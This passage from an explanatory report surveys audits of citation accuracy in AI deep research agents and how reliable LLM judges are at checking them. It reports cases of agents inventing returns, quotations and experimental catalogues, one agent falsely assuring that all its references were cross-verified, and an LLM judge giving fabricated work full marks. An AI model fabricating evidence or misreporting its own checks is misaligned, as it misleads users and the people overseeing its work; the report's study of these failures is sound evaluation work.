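### Precision and the number of citations

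Du and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone, included a citation check called FACT in their 100-task benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues later used the benchmark's reports for their link audit. In FACT, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement with its cited address. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, FACT keeps only one, so repeating a fact doesn't raise a report's score. The same model then reads the page and decides whether it contains enough evidence for the statement.

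FACT produces two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the average number that pass per report. Dividing the second by the first gives a rough total, and from that the number of unsupported citations in a typical report:

| Agent (2025) | Citation accuracy | Supported per report | Unsupported per report (estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
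| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI deep research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |

Google's and Grok's agents have almost the same precision, but a Google report would contain about 25 bad citations and a Grok report only about two. The Google report would also contain over 100 more good citations. Which report is better depends on whether the reader plans to check the citations.

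Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations were about as precise with a brief search (81.8%) as when it ran as a deep research agent (81.4%), but its supported citations rose from 33 to 111 per report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could search several times but was not a deep research agent, scored 93.7%, higher than any of the four agents, with about 32 supported citations per report. Perplexity's search-augmented models scored between 39% and 79%, all below the company's deep research agent.

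In their link audit, Rao and colleagues classed 13.3% of the links from Google's agent on this benchmark as apparently invented, which makes the agent's precision figure harder to interpret. If FACT counted such links as failures, they would make up most of the 18.6% of citations that failed, and the real pages would have supported nearly all the claims attributed to them. If FACT excluded them, the true precision of the reports was lower than 81%.

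Scores on the benchmark's leaderboard from before and after May 2026 are not directly comparable either. That month, Du and colleagues switched their official evaluator from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 because Google was retiring the Gemini model.

### The same tasks with more demanding prompts

The phone maker OPPO's AI team built a benchmark called FINDER from the same 100 tasks (*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, December 2025). The team thought the original prompts were too brief, so seven experts added requirements for the report's length, disciplinary scope and format. The team then ran FACT on the resulting reports.

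OpenAI's agent, running on o3, scored 66.0%, compared with 78.0% on the original prompts. Google's agent fell from 81.4% to 57.1%. OPPO's team attributes low scores on FINDER to the harder prompts, which require denser reasoning. A long list of requirements could well lead an agent to write sections for which it has found little evidence.

But other things changed besides the prompts. The team collected its reports months later and through the companies' APIs, and its checks were affected by the false link failures mentioned earlier.

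The share of Perplexity's citations that were supported fell from 90.2% to 5.3%, which is too low to believe. The team also reports an average of 29 supported citations per report. If both figures were right, each report would contain about 560 citations, compared with about 35 on the original benchmark. A technical failure seems likelier than a collapse in quality. The open-source models and agent frameworks that have results scored between 9% and 42%, and some of these figures may have the same problem.

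### Statements with and without citations

An agent can raise its precision by leaving doubtful claims uncited, and none of the precision scores above would reveal this. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) therefore tested cited and uncited statements separately.

The team started from published papers that survey the research on a topic, and had a language model write 100 prompts to which those papers would be the ideal answers. Each prompt set a cutoff date and told the agent not to cite the original survey, because some models had found and used it. In July 2025 the team collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's websites. It also tested four ordinary models with search tools, limited to five tool calls each.

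GPT-4o checked each cited statement by looking for the most relevant passage on the cited page and deciding whether the statement was consistent with it. The team removed uncited statements that were common knowledge or that the report's references already supported. Two Gemini models with web access then judged three times each whether each remaining uncited statement was true, and the team used the majority verdict.

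| System | Cited statements per report | Consistent with the source | Uncited statements per report | Judged true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI deep research | 88.2 | 78.9% | 38.9 | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | 49.6 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 14.9 | 73.7% | 17.1 | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 6.6 | 59.2% | 9.4 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 12.1 | 44.9% | 11.5 | 98.5% |
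| o3 with search | 16.2 | 31.4% | 11.5 | 82.2% |

The uncited statements look more reliable than the cited ones, but they were tested differently. A cited statement has to match one particular page, while an uncited one only has to be true according to something the judges found or believed. If a true statement about private homes cited the invented 2021 paper by Okafor and Lind, it would fail the test for cited statements, but it would pass the test for uncited ones if the citation were removed.

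The figures suggest that many citation failures are errors of sourcing rather than fact. In one example that Li and colleagues examined by hand, OpenAI's agent correctly described a method for training a model to write database queries and linked to the right paper, but credited it to "Kulkarni et al.". Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject, which the report did not cite.

OpenAI's agent did much better than o3 with ordinary search tools, even though the agent was built on o3. Li and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added training or a separate writing stage. The ordinary models' limit of five tool calls could also explain part of the gap, since it gave them much less opportunity to read what they cited.

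The benchmark also measures the share of an agent's references that appear in the original survey's bibliography, which was 38.5% for OpenAI's agent and 14.5% for Google's. The paper calls this share "precision", but it doesn't measure whether the references support the claims. Citing a good source that the human authors overlooked lowers the agent's score.

### Tasks drawn from real use

The tasks in these audits came from researchers, experts or existing papers, whereas Perplexity built *DRACO* (February 2026) from requests that people had made to its deep research product. The company sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, choosing those where the user then reacted badly or gave a thumbs-down. Language models removed personal information, made the requests more specific and filtered out those without clear criteria for success. The final set has 100 tasks in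 ten domains, including finance, law, medicine and shopping.

*DRACO* does not compare each claim with its cited page. Twenty-six experts helped to write a rubric for every task, with an average of 39 criteria. About 20 of these concern facts the report should state correctly, and about five concern its citations, mainly whether it cites the primary documents. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as unsupported claims, and an LLM judge decides whether the report meets it:

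score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all positive criteria

If a task's positive criteria are worth 40 points and a report earns 30 but loses 10 for an unsupported claim, the report scores 20/40, or 50%. Negative totals count as zero.

| System | Overall | Factual accuracy | Citation quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
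| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 62.9% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 54.9% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 52.1% | 51.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 46.7% | 42.1% |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 39.7% | 42.5% |

A citation quality of 65% means that the report earned 65% of the available points for citing the expected documents and avoiding the listed faults, not that 65% of its citations were good. A report can include an invented figure without losing points if no criterion covers it.

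Perplexity's product came first on a benchmark that Perplexity designed, which is reason for caution. The company did make the benchmark harder for its product by choosing requests that had left its own users dissatisfied, and by having experts revise the task or its rubric whenever the product scored above 90%. But the product probably benefited from tasks that reflect what Perplexity's customers ask for, and from added details of the kind that lead it to good results.

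It also compared its current product with OpenAI models from June 2025, and tested Claude without Anthropic's research mode, which was not available through the API. The top four systems ranked in the same order under three judges, but the leader's score ranged from 50% to 76%.

### Models released since spring 2026

The claim-by-claim audits above stop at models from early 2026, but tests of later models measure related things. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) asked deep research agents to find studies of how calcium binds to troponin, a muscle protein, and extract the measurements. Each agent ran five times. Five of the agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cited no invented papers.

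The data the agents extracted were much less reliable. Measured against a set that experts had compiled, Opus 4.8's data were 39.9% accurate. GPT-5.5 scored 37.1%, and a specialized scientific agent, Edison QA3, scored 34.6%. These figures are different from citation precision, and part of the shortfall may come from studies the agents never found, since even the best agent missed about half of the experts' references. Results also varied between runs. Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the references, so an audit that runs each question once may overstate or understate an agent's typical performance.

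*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) evaluated nine systems, including ChatGPT's deep research running on GPT-6, on 40 tasks. The team comes mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Meituan, a Chinese delivery company whose LongCat agent is one of the nine systems. A judge based on GPT-5.5 scores each report against human-reviewed criteria and also compares reports in pairs.

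Evidence accounts for 30% of the total score, but the judge requests a check of the cited page only when a claim could affect its verdict, and the result becomes part of a broader evidence rating. This is a sensible way to compare how useful reports are, but it doesn't measure what share of all citations support their claims. GPT-6's score therefore can't show whether citation precision has improved since the earlier audits.

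### Results by date and measure

The rows below use different tests, so the table does not show a trend. Even figures with similar names are based on different rules for dead links, partial support and uncited sentences.

| Published | Audit | Run by | Systems | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| June 2025 | Du and colleagues | University of Science and Technology of China, Metastone | Four agents | Citation accuracy (FACT) | 78–90% |
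| August 2025 | Li and colleagues | ByteDance | OpenAI's and Google's agents | Cited statements consistent with the source | 79% and 73% |
| September 2025 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Salesforce, Microsoft | Six deep research modes | Citation accuracy | 39–79% |
| September 2025 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Salesforce, Microsoft | Six deep research modes | Statements that no listed source supports | 13–98% |
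| December 2025 | *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | OPPO | OpenAI's and Google's agents | Citation accuracy (FACT), harder prompts | 66% and 57% |
| February 2026 | *DRACO* | Perplexity | Five agents and two Claude models | Rubric points for citations | 42–65% |
| May 2026 | *Cited but Not Verified* | PwC | 11 leading models in a research agent | Claims that the cited page supports | 39–77% |
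| June 2026 | Jeong | Jeong | Three models with downloadable weights | Citations whose abstract fully supports the claim | 4–41% |

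## How reliable the checkers are

Nearly all the error rates in the last table come from LLM judges, so they partly reflect how the judges behave. Evaluators usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The results vary widely and depend on how the evaluator sets up the comparison.

### How often judges and people agree

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, with answers from 45 search-augmented systems. TREC is an annual evaluation of search technology organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GPT-4o and trained NIST assessors each decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an answer. They chose the same label only 56% of the time, even though the passages were just 500 to 1,000 characters long, which should make the task easier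 than checking a deep research report.

| Label, for the same 6,742 pairs | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

If only full support counts, the score is 41% using the assessors' labels and 46% using GPT-4o's. If partial support also counts, the scores rise to 65% and 82%. Thakur and colleagues gave partial support half credit, and so did the organizers of the next year's evaluation (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

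GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, but it wasn't necessarily wrong. Another person re-assessed 537 of the pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.27) than with the assessors (0.07), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are low, which suggests that people have trouble applying the labels consistently.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied reports on computer science from systems including OpenAI's and Perplexity's. Its judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that Du and colleagues used in FACT. The judge agreed with human experts 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. FACT's relatively high scores may therefore be somewhat too high, although FACT gave the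 model different instructions.

Other judges are stricter than people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it called claims overstated more readily than the annotator did. The audit's three judges agreed with this annotator on 80–90% of claims and with a second annotator, who labelled different claims, on 90–95%.

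Some high agreement figures come from easier tests, in which people saw the automated judgment before giving their own. When the NIST assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing theirs, agreement rose from 56% to 72%. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement, but its annotators saw the judge's scores and reasoning and only judged whether they were reasonable. Those scores also rated the general quality of reports, not their citations. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences independently. The people agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.71), and the automated method matched their final labels on 76% of the sentences.

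### Experts tested on hidden claims

These comparisons treat human judgment as the standard. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by giving experts claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew.

The checkers were PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and three deep research systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, answered them. The student then chose three reports, one from each system, and labelled about 40 claims per report. The students had to decide whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each claim, which is a broader task than checking citations.

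About a quarter of the claims, 143 in all, were hidden tests. The researchers had altered 120 of these to make them wrong. One alteration swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each received credit for the other's finding. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

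Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many of the altered sentences. Their 39% error rate may not apply to ordinary claims, since most of the hidden ones contained subtle errors, but a citation audit needs to catch such errors.

Huang and colleagues then let AI agents dispute the experts' labels. An agent checked every claim and, where it disagreed with the current label, submitted its own verdict with evidence. The expert decided which case was stronger, without knowing how reliable the agent was. If the expert accepted the agent's verdict, it became the new label.

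Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after a round with a general-purpose agent. It reached about 86% after a round with DeepFact-Eval, a verifying agent that Huang and colleagues built, and 90.9% when DeepFact-Eval ran on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1. This table shows what happened in the first round, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after seeing the agent's case | Hidden claims |
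|---|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts accepted 32 of the agent's 40 valid corrections and only 4 of its 23 mistaken ones. The expert and the agent made the same error on 16 claims, and the procedure can't fix errors they share. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at a claim a second time, but the study didn't test that effect separately.

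Excluding the altered sentences, 27% of the test claims have a final label of unsupported. The average rate for whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers oversampled claims that an automatic check had flagged.

### How checkers err in both directions

DeepFact-Eval is itself a small research agent. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means in context. It then writes up to five search queries, and a cheaper model summarizes the pages they return. A summary may omit the detail needed to judge the claim, so the agent next asks specific questions about each document. For the planted roofs, it might ask whether the council measured the 2 °C difference in summer or over the whole year. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again before giving a verdict with reasons.

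Checking claims one at a time with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim, or several hundred dollars for a report with hundreds of claims. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with several existing checkers that also ran on GPT-4.1. These included SAFE, which checks claims against the short extracts in search results, and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking. The last column of this table applies each checker's error rates to the 40-claim report from the first section, in which sources supported 24 of the 30 cited claims (80%).

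| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted (estimate) | Score for a report with 80% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE | 41% | 18% | 36% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | 21% | 75% |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 71% | 93% |

The last column is only an illustration, because these checkers search the web, not just the cited page. But it shows how much the choice of checker could matter. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims, often because its extracts did not contain the evidence. An LLM judge that receives only the first few thousand characters of a page could reject supported claims for the same reason. GPT-Researcher often accepted a claim because it had found pages on the same topic, even if they did not establish the claim.

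DeepFact-Eval's reported accuracy may be overstated, because it helped revise the labels that Huang and colleagues used to score it. On two older collections of fact-checked claims, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it matched the existing labels 85% and 82% of the time. After people re-examined the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised their estimates of its accuracy to 95% and 93%. Those estimates are probably too high, because nobody re-examined the cases where the agent and the original label agreed, and both might have been wrong in some of them.

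### Planted faults that judges miss

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice faults planted in the work of deep research agents. A language model edited one step of an agent's trajectory, or one passage of its final report, to introduce a single fault. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was in the edited version but not the original, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

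The resulting test, called REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each with an original and an edited version. Of these, 140 have a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. In a report on investment, for example, the edit swapped two citation numbers. In one on nutrition, it changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound.

Fourteen models scored each of the two versions separately, and a model passed only if it scored the original higher. The highest pass rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 35% of the reports and GPT-5.4 on 38%. For evidence problems in reports, such as wrong citations and fabricated findings, the highest pass rate was 51.8%.

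These scores are low partly because a tie counted as a failure. Swapping two citation numbers may well leave a long report with the same grade on a five-point scale, even if the judge notices the swap. The results therefore cast more doubt on overall quality ratings than on claim-by-claim citation checks.

Judges did better when they scored one passage at a time. GPT-5.4's pass rate on reports rose from 38% to 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. These results support checking reports in small pieces, although both models still failed on more than 40% of the pairs.

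### Why audits of similar systems disagree

Even perfect judges would score the same report differently under different audits' rules. In the 40-claim report, excluding the 4 dead links raised precision from 80% to 92%. Suppose also that 6 of its 24 supported claims have only partial support, and that the cited pages support none of its 10 uncited claims.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
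| Exclude dead links and accept partial support | 24/26 | 92% |
| Count dead links as failures | 24/30 | 80% |
| Also reject partial support | 18/30 | 60% |
| Also apply nearby citations to uncited claims | 18/40 | 45% |

The last rule resembles the one in *Cited but Not Verified*, which may partly explain why that paper's scores for leading models (39–77%) were lower than FACT's (78–90%). The audits tested different systems, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the rules.

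Some audits report precision and recall separately to avoid mixing cited and uncited claims. Thakur and colleagues give half credit for partial support, so an answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one uncited sentence would have a precision of 75%, based on the two cited sentences, and a recall of 50%, based on all three.

Checkers can also underrate claims that need several pages to support them. The systems in the TREC evaluation could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but Thakur and colleagues had the resources to check only the first. A sentence that needed several passages for full support could therefore be rated partially supported at best.

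Auditors also differ in how they treat pages they can't open. Rao and colleagues did not count "forbidden" errors as dead links, whereas *Cited but Not Verified* counted them as failures. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out sources they couldn't open. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark can award half credit when only the source's title is available. An agent that cites many paywalled articles could do well in one of these audits and badly in another.

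Pages can also change between the agent's visit and the audit. If the council later corrected its result from 2 °C to 1.5 °C, a report that had accurately quoted the original figure would appear to have invented it. Auditors can avoid this by checking the report against the text saved in the agent's log, as Hirsch and colleagues did, but companies rarely release the logs of commercial products.

### Which comparisons hold up

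Rankings within a single audit are more reliable than the scores. GPT-4o and the NIST assessors disagreed on 44% of labels but ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Many individual errors cancel out over hundreds of sentences, and a judge that is equally lenient toward every system raises all the scores without changing the order.

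A ranking can still be wrong if the judge overrates one system. Hwang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.40 between their benchmark's scores for six systems and experts' overall preferences. It rose to 0.70 when they excluded Elicit, a research assistant whose reports the benchmark consistently rated higher than the experts did. The researchers suspect that their reformatting made Elicit's reports less appealing to the experts. For individual reports the correlation was 0.25, so a score for a single report is weak evidence of its quality.

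When two systems have similar scores, which one ranks higher can also depend on the measure. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) rated the factual support in four systems' reports on a scale from −1 to 1, and the top two scored 0.55 and 0.49. But the second-place system had a larger share of strongly supported claims, 71% compared with 69%.

The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini in *Cited but Not Verified* therefore probably reflects a real difference, though the models' citation habits may account for part of it. The 0.1-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is meaningless.

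Comparisons between audits are much weaker. Perplexity's agent scored 90% in FACT in 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% in *Cited but Not Verified* in 2026. A reader can't tell from these figures which system cites more accurately, or whether citations got worse in the meantime. To measure progress, an evaluator would have to run old and new systems on the same questions, with the same judge and rules.

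## Invented figures, quotations and findings credited to real sources

For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, OPPO's AI team read about 1,000 reports closely and sorted the errors into 14 types. The most common type, which the team calls "strategic content fabrication", made up nearly a fifth of all errors.

### How OPPO's team classified the errors

The reports came from the team's FINDER benchmark. The classification, called DEFT, follows grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance.

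Five language models from different companies did the first pass, working through the output of nine agents. For each task, a model first wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong. The five models then proposed short labels for the faults. They differed widely in how many they found: on one of the two batches, DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed 197 labels, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 proposed 17 each. The team merged similar labels and dropped rare ones until 51 remained. Three experts then tried out draft categories on samples of 24 to 54 records, over three rounds, and spent about five hours after each round settling their disagreements. This produced the 14 types:

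| Group | Type | What goes wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Reasoning (28.1%) | Failure to understand requirements | The report answers a different request | 10.6% |
| | Lack of analytical depth | The analysis stays on the surface | 11.1% |
| | Limited analytical scope | The report covers only part of the problem | 0.9% |
| | Rigid planning strategy | The agent keeps to a plan that has stopped working | 5.6% |
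| Retrieval (33.1%) | Insufficient external information acquisition | The agent relies on memory instead of searching | 16.3% |
| | Information handling deficiency | It finds a key fact but doesn't use it | 2.3% |
| | Information integration failure | Parts of the report contradict each other | 2.9% |
| | Information representation misalignment | Weak sources get the same weight as strong ones | 2.9% |
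| | Verification mechanism failure | The agent doesn't check its sources | 8.7% |
| Generation (38.8%) | Redundant content piling | The report repeats itself to fill space | 2.5% |
| | Structural organization dysfunction | The parts don't fit together | 2.3% |
| | Content specification deviation | The style or format is wrong for the task | 10.7% |
| | Deficient analytical rigor | Conclusions are vague or overconfident | 4.3% |
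| | Strategic content fabrication | Invented methods, data or cases imitate scholarship | 19.0% |

The team then tried the scheme on two agents it had held back, WebThinker and OpenManus, and needed no new types for 36 of their records. It also compared labels from four experts with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) between 0.74 and 0.92 for the three groups. But these figures cover whole groups, not how well people and the model agreed on which passages were invented. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on agents that run experiments and write papers about them. It found no study that had compared verdicts on such papers, claim by claim, with labels from people who hadn't seen the verdicts.

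In the paper's own sample analysis of a report on add-ons for the note-taking app Obsidian, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly labels "Obsidian Bases" as the agent's invention. Obsidian (2025) announced Bases on August 18, 2025, as a core plugin that turns notes into a database, roughly as the agent had described it. Gemini also called two dates in July 2025 "entirely false future events", so it seems to have judged the report against training data that ended before then. The team used such analyses to develop its categories, but it is unclear how much they affected the final counts. Still, anyone who labels a claim as invented because it sounds unfamiliar can make the same mistake.

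### What a fifth of the errors means

The 19% is a share of the errors the team recorded, not the share of reports or claims that contained an invention. An agent with two fabrications among 10 errors would have the same share as one with 100 among 500.

The paper does contain enough information to work out how often some agents made errors of the generation group as a whole. It converts the number of errors on the 100 tasks into a score:

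score = 100 × cos(errors ÷ 100 × 90°)

Solving this for the number of errors gives whole numbers, as it should:

| System | Published generation score | Generation errors on 100 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 89.80 | 29 |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 45.40 | 70 |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 43.99 | 71 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30.90 | 80 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.28 | 87 |

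The formula only works for up to 100 errors, so the team presumably counted each report at most once. The figures include reports that were merely repetitive or in the wrong format, and the paper doesn't give a score for fabrication alone. Google's low figure is also doubtful, because Google's scores for the three groups average 92 but the paper gives 73. The averages for the other four systems in the table match their scores.

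A broader definition of fabrication would have produced a share above 19%, because OPPO's team put some reports with invented content into other categories. For example, Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using statistics from bibliographic databases. It planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, found that it couldn't access the databases, and filled in the chapters with material it generated itself. The team used this report as its example of a different category, rigid planning.

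FINDER's demanding prompts probably also encouraged fabrication. One, on the investment philosophies of three well-known investors, called for "authoritative empirical data support". Another called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches the web can't conduct. The agent should say so, but the prompt encourages it to write something that looks like the result of interviews. Rates of fabrication on ordinary questions could well be lower.

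The team defines "strategic" fabrication as producing plausible but unfounded material that imitates scholarly rigor "to create a false impression of credibility". That fairly describes the effect on a reader, but it doesn't establish that the agent intended to deceive anyone, because a model that fills a familiar kind of sentence with a likely-looking number would produce the same page. The study didn't test for intent, or for the preference implied by the title of The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts than say "I don't know"*. It did find that fabrication tended to occur together with poor retrieval, which fits the simpler explanation that agents fill gaps in what they retrieved.

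### A fund's return of exactly 30.2%

The team's main example of fabrication comes from the task about the investors Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and Duan Yongping. Kimi K2, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote that the "Duan Yongping Family Fund" had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year between 2003 and 2023, and compared this with a world stock index.

A reader could check whether any such audited results were public. Duan is a private investor whose detailed performance generally isn't public, so a return given to a tenth of a percentage point had no likely source. The size of the return is another reason to check it, since 30.2% a year for 20 years would multiply the fund's money almost 200-fold.

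The same report described Duan building a $60 million stake in Apple within six weeks. It also supplied the assumptions behind his valuation, in details that read as though someone had seen his notes. One assumption was that 350 million "high-net-worth" Chinese people would each spend $1,000 on a smartphone every 30 months. That would be about a quarter of China's population, far too many to count as wealthy.

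OPPO's team is right to call the return only "likely fabricated", because it inferred this from the absence of public data and didn't report searching everything the agent had retrieved. Some obscure web page might contain the number, but a reader should treat the number as worthless until someone produces that page.

### The 24 references that were all "cross-verified"

Another task required original research on AI-based psychological counselling, published in top journals since 2020, and excluded review articles. The agent, which the paper doesn't name, delivered a report with 24 references and said that all of them "have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements".

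This assurance was much easier to check than Duan's returns. Several links failed or led to nonexistent entries in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Links can fail for innocent reasons, as the link audit showed, but one reference that did exist, "Is AI the Future of Mental Healthcare?", was a review or commentary, which the user had ruled out. Because the agent had vouched for every reference, that one article proved the assurance false.

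The team classified this case as a verification failure. The invented assurance may harm readers more than the bad links do, because it makes people less likely to check the links and find the problem.

### Wrong names, dates and links

Other errors occur in mostly accurate sentences that cite a real source. In the ReportBench case of the database-query method wrongly credited to Kulkarni, OpenAI's agent cited a numbered section of the paper, and Li and colleagues found that the section did describe a reward scheme for training such models. The mistake was visible only in the paper's list of authors, so a checker that compares the claim with the most relevant passage could easily miss it. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had come across Kulkarni's work in training and attached the name to a similar paper.

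Their other example comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools. It described a system that counts bus passengers from video with "high accuracy" and linked to a paper on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work. The link contained what looked like the paper's title, but the page didn't exist, which revealed the problem. Transport companies may well use cameras to count passengers, but the claim of high accuracy had no source to support it.

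*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports, found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's page on the case. The timetable on that page lists the closing date as 3 November. A link check or a quick look at the page would miss the error, because the page exists and covers the right investigation, and only the date in the timetable contradicts the claim.

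In a second example, the report gave the price of the software company Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as $35 billion, which other sources confirmed, but the link it cited was dead. The Wayback Machine had no copy of the page, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the page had never existed. They are probably right, but the archive doesn't save every page, so a missing copy isn't proof.

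Agents that do their own research can also invent figures about their work. *Beyond fabrication* cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro that was comparing two historical texts on heredity and environment. The agent wrote that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 passages in one text and 14 assertions in the other.

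No such catalogue existed. The agent's code contained only 10 features for one side of the comparison and 11 for the other, each with a score the agent had chosen. Nobody could have discovered this from the report alone, since both texts were real and the numbers were plausible. The researchers found it by checking the report against the code. An LLM judge that hadn't done so gave the work full marks on every dimension.

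### Invented and altered quotations

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often deep research agents invent or alter quotations. The citation audits count a misquotation as an unsupported claim, and DEFT has no separate type for it. In the closest example from OPPO's paper, Kimi K2 credited Munger with an internal rule that borrowing "must not exceed half of the historical maximum market drawdown", and the team found this nearly impossible to verify.

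The gap is surprising because quotations are easier to check than most claims. A program can search the cited page for a quotation's exact words, whereas checking a paraphrase requires judging its meaning. The program would need some leeway for translations and omissions, but far less than an LLM judge needs when a source only partly supports a claim.

Better figures exist for AI search assistants, a kind of search-augmented model. The largest set comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public media organizations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, these organizations asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Journalists then checked whether each direct quotation matched the cited source and was attributed to the right speaker.

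The BBC and EBU found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. Those figures imply a rate of roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. An answer counts as a failure if even one of its quotations has a significant problem, so the share of individual quotations with problems could be considerably lower.

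The journalists' examples include several different faults:

- **Invention.** Gemini wrote that Hungary's Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU. The phrase, in quotation marks, was not in the cited source.
- **Altered wording.** Perplexity quoted the British union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts".
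- **Altered meaning.** The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's version of the sentence, Turkey's government had left them "unmet".
- **Wrong speaker.** ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words were those of his economy minister, as the cited article made clear.

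In a fifth case, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually called them "a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had accurately reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, putting only that one word in quotation marks, and ChatGPT had apparently extended the quotation to include the journalists' words.

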